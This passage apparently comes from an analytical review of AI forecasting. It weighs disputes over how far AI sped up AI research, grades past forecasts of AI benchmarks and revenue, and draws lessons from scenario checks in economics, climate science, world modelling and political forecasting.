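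The shape of Anthropic's curve is also open to dispute. A single jump at Claude Mythos followed by the old rate of progress fits the data from public models alone. The internal models rule out a jump with no later acceleration, but dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of redrawn versions of METR's graph, finds that a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate fits quite well. A forecaster should extend the faster rate into 2027 but not the jump, which may have come from a one-time increase in model size.

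New training methods are another possible cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of progress across the field and compared how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But OpenAI released the first reasoning model in September 2024, well within METR's baseline period, so these models can't easily explain why progress sped up again a year later.

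### How much of the speedup came from AI?

The most important disagreement is about the computing power used for experiments. Tadepalli notes that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause but did not rule out experimental compute. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 even if AI helped no more than before. If the effects multiply, everything else would account for a factor of about 1.5 of the 1.9. Tadepalli thinks such an increase in compute is very likely, since a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more of it.

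Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, instead assumes that growth in research labor had accelerated but growth in computing power had not. Anthropic's figures for experimental compute could show which assumption is right, but they are not public.

A second dispute is whether AI helped enough to double the pace. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates how much research labor would have to speed up to produce that result. Progress comes from both better algorithms and training compute, so doubling it through algorithms alone requires them to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra allows for 2 to 3 times, because the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental compute stays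 on trend, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Because the easiest ideas are found first, keeping up the new pace would by now take a labor speedup of perhaps 10 times.

Tadepalli finds even an uplift of 7 hard to believe, although Anthropic's staff had reported about 12 in informal polls, which seems to confirm the estimate. By his calculation, a company with an uplift of 7 would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about a similar trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to use its best models instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3, enough to speed up overall progress by only 10–12%.

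The two figures are less contradictory than they look. OpenAI's question compared new AI with older AI, which was already useful, so its answer leaves out the benefit of the older AI. Anthropic's polls probably overstate the benefit. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people reported that AI tools had made them 3 times as fast, but that the value of their work had risen only 1.4 to 2 times. The true uplift could be anywhere between 1.3 and 12. Cotra's match between 10 and 12 is weak support, because the 10 depends on the assumption that AI caused the doubling.

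### Relying on runs that were nearly ruled out

The February 2027 date has another weakness. Lifland and colleagues got the date by selecting the runs that matched METR's result, without changing the model or its ranges of inputs. Those runs came from the extreme end of the model's predictions, where its authors had the least reason to check that it gave sensible results.

In the median selected run, AI already had the research judgment of a median human researcher in September 2026, which is one reason the filtered model predicts an earlier date than the simple extrapolation does. This level of judgment can be checked against real AI systems from that month. If their judgment was much worse, the runs reached 1.7 for the wrong reason and are a poor guide to 2027.

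The surprise should also lower confidence in the model itself. Suppose someone had 80% confidence in the model, which gave a 1.7-fold speedup a 4% chance, and 20% in a rival that gave it a 15% chance. Multiplying each confidence by the corresponding chance gives 0.032 and 0.030, so confidence in the model falls to about 52%. The group looked for the source of the error but reached no strong conclusion. A better model might predict earlier or later dates, so the surprise should mainly widen the range of dates. The simpler extrapolations, which don't use the filter, still give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The case for moving the August forecasts earlier is therefore much stronger than the case for February 2027.

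### Which hypotheses should move, and how far?

The same report can support one claim more strongly than another. Davidson considers it strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which progress then keeps accelerating until AI becomes superintelligent. For an explosion to happen, better AI must supply much more research labor, that labor must increase total research effort, and the extra effort must improve AI enough to keep progress accelerating. The report provides the most evidence about the first condition. It also suggests that extra labor would help somewhat despite a shortage of computing power for experiments, though the shortage could still slow progress later.

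Tadepalli makes a similar point about the group's forecast for AGI. People who expect a long wait between automated AI research and AI that outperforms experts in every field often argue that data from those other fields will be slow to collect. Both they and people who expect a shorter wait could have expected faster progress inside an AI company, so METR's finding has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two views.

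Tadepalli thinks people updated too quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also worries that some overreacted, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But he thinks the move toward earlier dates was correct, and that many forecasters should have made it months earlier, based on what the companies were already saying.

Bayes' rule supports part of that complaint. The consistency rule for the branches of a tree applies here, so a forecaster who would raise an estimate after one result has to lower it after the opposite one. Suppose someone gave a 30% chance to a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and thought METR was equally likely to report a large acceleration or none. If a report of a large acceleration would raise their estimate to 50%, a report of none should lower it to 10%. Anyone who would stay near 30% after a report of none should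 have started closer to 40%.

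## How accurate have other forecasts about AI been?

Most people who have made checkable forecasts about AI since 2022 expected it to improve more slowly than it did. Forecasters also underestimated AI revenue and overestimated public concern about AI, but most were right that it would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic growth.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. By the summer of 2025, 38 of them had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities each group gave to four AI results that later occurred.

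| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (expert knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

All four results depend on how fast language models improved, so each group's error was closer to one large misjudgment than to four separate ones. If the results were unrelated, the experts' forecasts would imply a probability of about 0.2% that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' about 0.003%, a ratio of 65 to 1.

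Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. This may be partly because the experts predicted faster technical progress in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million.

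Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the mix of questions, many of which were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Predicting no change worked well overall, although it must have failed badly on the AI benchmarks. The median of all participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's, but still did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

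### The expert panel's numbers

The institute's monthly panel of 339 experts, whose vote on three scenarios for 2030 was hard to interpret, also makes numerical forecasts. Actual results passed several of these forecasts long before their deadlines.

| Quantity | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | 75% by the end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) | 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
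| Time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours on May 8, 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $105 billion by August 2026 |

The best FrontierMath score was 19% in April 2025, shortly before Murphy and colleagues first asked the panel the question. 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by the end of 2030, and the public's median forecast was 50%. According to Todd, the best score reached 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% nine months later.

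The size of that error is uncertain because the benchmark changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update in June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems, but the panel's question concerns the version from April 2025. Suppose, as an invented example, that the errors limited even a perfect solver to 70% on the old version. A forecast of 75% for such a solver would be too high for the old version and far too low for the corrected one. Missing the forecast because of those errors would not show that the experts had been too optimistic about AI, but the institute still has to settle the question by its own rules.

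LiveCodeBench Pro is a test of difficult programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the test's hard problems just after the panel had forecast that score for 2030. According to a footnote, the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Before that, the top four models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them.

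A model with a true success rate from about 15% to 58% could plausibly solve five problems out of 15. The question is also about the best score on a changing set of problems, which favors high results. A model that solves 25% of such problems in the long run would score about 34% on the best of three sets of 15. The panel was still much too cautious, since Todd puts the top score at the end of 2025 at 53%.

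When the survey began in April 2026, the best time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the same figure given by METR's estimated long-run trend of doubling every seven months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

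The same experts' median forecast for when the horizon would reach eight hours was 2030. The superforecasters' median was 2028 and the public's was 2037. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about 1.2 doublings. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the horizon would reach eight hours in the second half of 2027. For the experts' median to be right, progress would have to slow to one doubling every two years or more.

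Revenue also grew faster than expected. Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

### One year ahead

People who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. The AI Digest, which explains AI to general readers, collected forecasts from 421 people of where a set of indicators would stand at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

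| Indicator | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; an expert's reference solution scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
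| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast involved some luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high after it, and the two errors largely canceled out.

An outdated starting figure explains almost half of the revenue error. The survey gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion for the companies' annual revenue, based partly on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year, the correct total was about $6.4 billion. A forecast of $16 billion implies growth by a factor of 3.4, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have led to $21.8 billion. The old figure therefore made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.36, and underestimated growth made it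 too low by a further factor of 1.40. Multiplied together, these give the full error, a factor of 1.9.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the result. On average, 77% of the ranges did, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did. The revenue ranges were all forecasts of the same number, so the 58% reflects a single result that surprised many respondents.

### Do accurate forecasters agree about the long run?

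So far, short-run accuracy has not shown whose views of the distant future deserve trust, although the tournament's organizers hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as well as people who expected a longer wait (p = 0.39).

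These results are weak evidence that no relationship exists, because measured accuracy contains so much luck. Random error in a measurement shrinks its correlation with anything else:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in measured accuracy that reflects skill).

If skill accounts for a tenth of the variation, a true correlation of 0.4 will appear as 0.4 × √0.1, or about 0.13. With 169 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so the tournament could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.4.

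A longer list of questions would reduce the noise, but short-run accuracy might still be a poor guide to long-run accuracy. Someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and powerful AI to take decades, because they think benchmarks measure little of what real work requires. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that powerful AI is several decades away. Short-run accuracy might also be a poor guide to who is right about risk. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did, and in the extinction study by McCaslin and colleagues they also gave much lower odds of extinction. But faster progress than someone expected doesn't show that AI is more likely to kill everyone.

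The panel's dates for AGI have the same problem. In spring 2026 the median expert expected that if a majority of the panel ever agrees this century that AGI exists, it will do so by 2050. AGI here means AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's poor record on benchmarks is a reason to expect AGI sooner than the panel does, but how much sooner depends on how closely progress on benchmarks tracks progress in those occupations.

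### Todd's comparison

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who had argued in a March 2025 article that AGI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030, compared several groups' forecasts. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, that AI experts had underestimated it by less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Anyone who expected what the leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

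Todd's own forecasts for the panel were higher than most, but two were still clearly too low: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro. A forecast of a six-hour time horizon seemed on track. Todd thought a forecast of $225 billion in revenue might prove too optimistic, though not by enough to put the result outside the stated confidence interval. Todd blamed the misses partly on uncertainty about whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, which led to forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. Another mistake was to think of benchmark gains in percentage points. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 5% to 10% is followed by a rise to 20%, not 15%.

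The timing of the comparison favors its conclusion. Events can show by July that a forecast for the end of 2026 was too low, but they can't show it was too high until the year is over. Suppose ten of twenty year-end forecasts will prove too low and ten too high. If events have passed six of the low ones by October, a review that month will find six forecasts that were too low and none that were too high. A few of Todd's comparisons avoid this problem because they use results from the end of 2025, but the revenue and time-horizon comparisons don't.

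The results also depend on which questions are compared. Most are about benchmarks and revenue, where AI has advanced especially fast. The panel made forecasts about driverless cars, electricity use and drug discovery too, but most of those can't be checked for years.

Todd also has a stake in the answer. Critics accused the March 2025 article of repeating company leaders' hype, so a finding that the hype was nearly right vindicates Todd. But Todd reports personal misses in detail, including a forecast that AI had a 7% chance of solving a famous open mathematics problem by the end of 2027, and the tournament results support the same conclusion without depending on Todd's choices. The claim that "almost everyone" was too slow is harder to defend, because the 2025 survey's respondents got two benchmarks almost exactly right and overestimated a third, and *AI 2027* described faster progress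 than occurred.

How accurate company leaders' predictions appear depends heavily on how a grader treats lateness. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" public predictions, and only one of the five that had settled by September 2026 was a hit. Three of the four misses came from leaders of AI companies: Elon Musk on AI smarter than any human, Dario Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, and Sam Altman on agents joining the workforce. Under Todd's rule, a prediction could come true a year late without being faulted, but in the ledger it is a miss. In terms of the pace multiplier, events that were predicted to take six months but take six to 18 are moving at between 100% and 33% of the predicted speed. A pace of 33% is a large error by the standard the AI Futures Project applies to itself.

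### Hits, misses and partial credit

Many graders give each prediction a verdict instead of using probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has done this for longer than most. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next year, which the next edition grades. Of the 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, 33 were right, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong.

The success rate is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if partial hits get half credit and 67% if they get full credit. The 2025 predictions had two hits, five partial hits and three misses, so the same methods give 20%, 45% and 70%. The report grades its own predictions and advises readers to treat the partial verdicts with suspicion.

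With half credit, predictions about industry scored 75% and those about geopolitics and investment scored 38% each. But the last two categories had only four predictions each, so one more hit instead of a miss would have raised either score to 63%. The authors think that most misses were errors of timing. For example, they predicted in 2018 that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this as a miss a year later, but by 2022 chips were at the center of American export controls. They still defend the one-year deadline, and rightly, because it is hard to show that a prediction without a deadline was wrong.

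Hit rates are hard to compare without knowing how likely the predicted events were. A 48% hit rate therefore doesn't by itself make these authors better forecasters than the people in AI Forecast Ledger, whose settled predictions had a combined hit rate of 20%, or worse than somebody with 80%. Suppose Noor gets eight out of ten predictions right and Oscar gets four out of ten, but well-informed outsiders would have given each of Noor's events a 90% chance and each of Oscar's a 15% chance. They would have expected nine hits from Noor and one or two from Oscar. Noor did slightly worse than expected, while Oscar did far better, since a list like his would produce four or more hits by luck only about 5% of the time.

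The State of AI Report similarly argues in its own defense that most of its predictions are about unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition, and that a list predicting that nothing unusual would happen would score well but be useless. The events may have been unlikely, but readers can't check because nobody recorded how likely they seemed beforehand.

Hit rates are even harder to calculate for long-range predictions. *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. A scorecard two years later rated three of its main predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. The on-track predictions included rapid growth in computing power and investment. Only the wrong prediction had a final verdict, so the essay's hit rate was zero out of one, or three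 out of four if "on track" counts as a success.

Even the one clear miss depends on interpretation. Aschenbrenner expected models with freely downloadable weights to fade as companies guarded their methods, but the best of them were only about three to six months behind the leading private models. On a narrower reading, he predicted only that the best models would remain private, and they had. The scorecard uses the broader reading because the essay's case for treating AI secrets as a national security priority depends on it.

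Cotra's predictions for 2026 avoid some of these problems because each has a probability. In January, she listed five tasks in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that she gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she gave about a 20% chance. By mid-August, AI had done two of the easier tasks, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third, making a simple but passable story game. It was close to making a coherent four-minute video, and it was unclear whether it could organize a child's birthday party. Of the harder tasks, it had arguably managed one, writing a publishable mathematics paper, and was still far from being able to organize a wedding.

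In an August review in Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra concludes that AI was reaching the milestones 30–50% faster than predicted. This estimate is a judgment about how early AI completed each task, because the probabilities alone can't establish the pace. If AI had exactly an 80% chance of completing each of the five easier tasks, and the tasks were unrelated, it would complete all five about a third of the time. If it does so by December and also completes two of the harder tasks, the Brier score would be 0.16, which is what a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect from these probabilities. Cotra also acknowledges that tasks chosen because they are easy to specify tend to be easier for AI.

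### Capabilities and their effects

Even before the current boom, forecasts of what AI could do erred differently from forecasts of its effects on the world. An analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by the funder Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Economic forecasts have since been too low, at least for revenue.

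In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that the people who forecast AI capabilities well have a much worse record on politics and culture. Nardo's main example is *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. It correctly predicted that chatbots would learn to reason in notes to themselves and then become agents, and it was about right on the size of the largest training run in 2024. But it predicted that the internet would split into ideological camps, which did not happen. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda, which Kokotajlo has said fell short of what he expected.

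Nardo's explanation is that capabilities follow trends that a forecaster can extend on a graph, while a government's reaction to a warning sign does not. The failed forecasts of China's centralization and of public concern about AI fit this pattern. So do the State of AI Report's low scores on geopolitics, though four predictions are weak evidence. But the forecasts from the panel's superforecasters and experts show that having a trend to extend isn't enough, because forecasters also have to believe it will continue.

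Forecasts of AI's effects also suffer from poor data. According to Todd, most panelists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the real figure was 5.7%. They apparently underestimated the level of use again, but they may have overestimated its growth. The panel's question gave a starting value of 2%, so they were predicting that use would double. Murphy and colleagues note that a later version of the same research put the starting value at 1.6–6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the 5.7% is comparable with that revised value, use grew by only about 40%.

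The panel's larger forecasts about society can't be checked until after 2030. By then the median expert expects driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips, up from 0.27%, and AI to consume 7% of the country's electricity, up from about 1%. No official source reported the share of driverless trips when the panel answered, so the institute estimated the 0.27% from company announcements and market data. An error in that estimate could mislead forecasters, as the old revenue figure did.

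## What have economics and climate science learned from checking scenarios?

Scenario forecasts about AI are too recent for anyone to have checked many of them. In other fields, researchers can compare decades of scenarios and long-range forecasts with what happened.

### The Federal Reserve's alternative scenarios

The staff of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, prepare a baseline forecast of the economy's most likely course for the committee that sets interest rates. They also give the committee alternative scenarios, such as a housing slump or faster productivity growth. Herbst, Konzem and Scofield (2026) collected 1,265 of these alternative scenarios in *Alternative Scenarios at the Federal Reserve from 1968 to 2020*.

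The researchers sorted the scenarios by cause into six categories: demand, supply, events abroad, financial markets, government policy and public expectations. A language model made the first classification from the staff's descriptions. They then changed about 2% of the labels and added another 16% that the model had left out.

The range of a set can be measured by whether its scenarios put growth and inflation above or below the baseline, which gives four combinations. Of the 168 sets since 2000, 42% had a scenario for all four combinations and 88% for at least three. The number of scenarios on each side of the baseline is a poor guide to the odds, because the staff did not present more low-growth scenarios when they thought growth was more likely to fall below the baseline than to exceed it.

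Herbst and colleagues then checked which scenario in each set came closest to actual growth and inflation a year later. Scenarios about financial markets consistently beat the baseline around the financial crisis, from 2006 to 2009, while the baseline was often closest in the calm years from 2012 to 2017. Overall, the baseline was closest 16% of the time, barely more than the 14% expected from picking a scenario at random.

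The baseline may still have been a good forecast. Suppose the baseline for growth is 2%, and actual growth follows a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Six alternatives lie at 0.5%, 1%, 1.5%, 2.5%, 3% and 3.5%. The baseline is closest only if growth falls between 1.75% and 2.25%, which happens about 20% of the time, yet the baseline has the smallest average squared error of the seven. Counting how often each forecast is closest penalizes a central forecast for having alternatives close to it on both sides. Herbst and colleagues conclude only that the alternatives were plausible.

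With roughly fifty scenarios a year to choose from, it is not surprising that one closely matches two numbers, and the story behind the numbers can still be wrong. Their list of the closest match in each year includes impressive titles, such as "Housing Slump" from June 2006, but the closest match for 2018 was a March scenario called "Recession", and no recession followed within the year. In a scenario of the same name from that September, growth equals the baseline until the recession begins in 2021, so the scenario can match events closely for years before its main event is due.

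Actual outcomes were about as widely spread as the scenarios, but during the financial crisis and the pandemic even the closest scenario was sometimes off by more than 2.5 points.

AI forecasters could copy the test of coverage. A group that updates its forecasts every quarter could publish a baseline with several alternatives, and check that they include faster and slower progress, each with strong and weak regulation. *AI 2027* would do badly on this test, because both its endings assume rapid progress. The Federal Reserve's record is much less useful for judging how accurate AI scenarios will be, because its staff repeatedly forecast the same two official statistics a year ahead, while most AI scenarios cover several years and describe changes with no close precedent.

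### Wrong emissions or wrong physics?

A climate projection combines an assumption about future emissions, which depend on economies and governments, with a physical model of how strongly temperature responds to them. If the projected temperature is wrong, the error could come from either the assumption or the model.

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) separated the two errors in 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. It first compared projected warming with observed warming. Ten projections were consistent with the observations, meaning the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

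They then took account of radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other influences. Dividing the warming by the change in forcing gives the strength of the response. The researchers expressed it as the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which adds 3.7 watts per square meter:

implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing.

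By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with the observations.

The best-known case is a 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA. Scenario B, which they considered most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%. More than half of that error came from the assumed forcing, which grew 27% faster than the real forcing. The model's warming per unit of forcing was roughly 21% too high (1.54/1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty.

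The rise from 10 to 14 overstates how much the adjustment helped. The average skill score, relative to predicting no change, was 0.69 both before and after. The uncertainty was also wider for most projections after the adjustment, which makes it easier for them to count as consistent.

Some projections did worse after the adjustment, because it exposed errors that had canceled out. Several models from the 1970s ignored the time that oceans take to absorb heat, so their response to forcing was too strong. They also left out greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide, so their forcing was too weak. One of them, from 1970, had matched the observed warming almost perfectly but failed the test of its response to forcing.

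### An AI forecast with the wrong computing power

The same method can separate a forecast of computing power from a forecast of its effect on AI capability. In an invented example, Priya and Quentin predict how much the best score on an index of AI capability will rise in two years.

| | Growth in training compute | Points per tenfold growth | Rise in the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya's forecast | 10 times | 15 | 15 |
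| Quentin's forecast | 10 times | 9 | 9 |
| Result | 4 times | 15 | 9 |

Fourfold growth is 0.6 of a tenfold step on a logarithmic scale, so the index rises by 0.6 × 15 = 9 points. Quentin's forecast is right and Priya's is 67% too high. But Priya was right about the effect of compute, while Quentin made two errors that canceled out. If compute then grows tenfold with the same effect, Priya's rule will give the correct rise of 15 points and Quentin's will give 9.

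The early results for AI 2027 seem to show the opposite error from Priya's. In the February 2026 grading, computing power was mostly on pace while the leading coding benchmark and uplift lagged, which suggests that AI 2027 overestimated what the available compute would achieve. However, the very large training run it predicted for 2025 had probably not happened. If the size of the largest run matters more than the total supply of chips, part of the error was in the compute forecast.

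This separation is harder for AI than for climate. The physics of warming stays the same, but better algorithms let developers build more capable models with the same compute each year, so a grader would need to track algorithms as a third factor. Impressive models also attract money for more chips, so capability affects compute. Outsiders can estimate training compute only roughly.

With so many uncertain factors, forecasters could blame any failed forecast on compute. They can prevent this by publishing both the amount of compute they expect and the effect they expect it to have. Hausfather and colleagues could test early climate models only because the original papers included both the assumed drivers of warming, such as greenhouse gas levels, and the warming projected from them. A wrong date is still a problem for someone who planned around it, whatever caused the error.

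### The Limits to Growth

In 1972, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a bestseller about whether economic growth could continue on a finite planet. Their computer model, World3, simulated population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources from 1900 to 2100. In its "standard run", which assumed that existing patterns would continue, the global economy and population collapsed in the 21st century. The researchers called their graphs predictive "only in the most limited sense of the word", but others have since compared them with what happened.

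*A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality* (Turner, 2008) compared three of the scenarios with data for 1970 to 2000. The standard run fitted best. Its industrial output per person and its pollution were each within about 15% of the data for 2000, while pollution in the other two scenarios was less than half the observed level. Its population figure was also close, but partly because errors in its birth and death rates canceled out.

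Herrington (2021) repeated the exercise in *Update to limits to growth*, using newer data, ten variables and four scenarios from a 2004 version of the model.

| Scenario | What happens this century | Variables for which it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Collapse as resources run out | 4 |
| Business as usual with twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Comprehensive technology | Decline without collapse | 7 |
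| Stabilized world | Population and welfare level off | 3 |

The counts add up to more than ten because tied scenarios each get credit. For two variables, no scenario fitted well enough to count. Civilization collapses in only one of the two leading scenarios, but the two barely differ before 2020. Herrington acknowledges that one more year of data could change which scenario fits some variables best.

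The main objection to both comparisons is that all the scenarios in the book still show a growing economy in 2000, so data up to then can't confirm a later collapse. Turner argues that the match still supports the model, because its parts are so closely connected that a serious flaw in one would produce errors in several others. The match is some evidence that World3 describes growth well, but much weaker evidence about what ends growth, because the limits had hardly begun to have an effect.

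Updating the model also postponed the test. The new version was recalibrated with data up to about 1990, and Herrington notes that its scenarios diverge later than those in the original. A forecaster who revises a model used to forecast AI should therefore keep scoring the old version too.

AI scenarios have the same problem even when they don't split at a point as clear as the vote in AI 2027. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 in two scenarios. In one it doubles every year, and in the other it grows at almost the same pace at first but levels off at 100. After four years the figures are 16 and 13.9, a gap of 13%, which is too small to reliably tell which scenario is right if measurements can be off by 20%. After ten years the figures are 1,024 and 91. Authors can calculate before publication when their scenarios will differ by more than the likely measurement error.

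### Political forecasts over 25 years

Few people have recorded probabilities for events decades away and then waited to score them. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasts covered which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. The researchers chose these subjects because change is slow but not negligible.

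The table shows average Brier scores over all three horizons, and skill relative to someone who always gave the overall frequency of the events.

| Subject | Experts' Brier score | Others' Brier score | Experts' skill | Others' skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 | 56% | 25% |
| Borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | 24% | 28% |

Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders, and accuracy fell faster with time for the border forecasts. One explanation, from the 2023 commentary *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, is that nuclear proliferation is so technical that even well-informed outsiders miss important facts.

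The result rests on little evidence. Only 13 people took part in 1988, including 4 nuclear experts, and 34 in 1997, including 11. India, Pakistan and North Korea were the only countries that changed status. Their changes produced ten positive outcomes when each year and horizon is counted separately, and half of those came from Pakistan's tests in 1998. The significance test treated these overlapping outcomes as unrelated, so it overstates how certain the experts' advantage is. Tetlock and colleagues describe their questions as easy ones from a placid period of history.

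The study gives some reason to trust specialists' forecasts of AI developments that are slow and have visible technical requirements, such as which countries will learn to make advanced chips. But important quantities in AI itself can double within a year, so the study gives little reason to trust anyone's 25-year forecast of it.

The forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too little for longer periods. For example, a constant 10% chance in each five-year period compounds to 41% over 25 years. The risks from AI are unlikely to stay constant, but the calculation is still a useful check on forecasts that give an event nearly the same probability by 2030 as by 2050.

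In 1997 the nuclear experts gave, on average, a 5% chance of nuclear war within ten years, and the others gave 13%. The experts scored better because no nuclear war happened. If one had, their average log score would have been −3.21, compared with −2.63 for the others. Similarly, in every year without an AI catastrophe, people who think one is unlikely will outscore people who give it a higher probability, even if the higher probability is closer to the truth.

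### Social scientists against simple rules

In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) asked researchers to predict 12 monthly measures of American society, including life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias. In May 2020, 86 teams made forecasts for the next twelve months. That November, 120 teams made forecasts for the next six months. All the teams received data from previous years.

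The organizers compared the teams' forecasts with three simple rules: repeat the historical average, let the latest value drift at random, or extend a straight line. In the first round, the teams beat all three rules on only one of 12 measures and did no better than members of the public on eight. In the second round, they beat all three rules on five measures.

Beating all three rules is a demanding standard, because nobody knows beforehand which rule will work best. The teams did better than the average performance of the rules on three measures in the first round and seven in the second. The pandemic also made the first round unusually difficult. Several measures shifted sharply and then began to return to normal, so the teams' errors were larger in the first six months than in the last six.

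Teams did better if they used past data, kept their statistical models simple, had published research on the subject or had entered forecasting contests before. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. New information helped. Forecasts for the same six months had about 22% less error when teams made them in the autumn instead of the spring. But teams that revised earlier forecasts did no better than newcomers with the same data.

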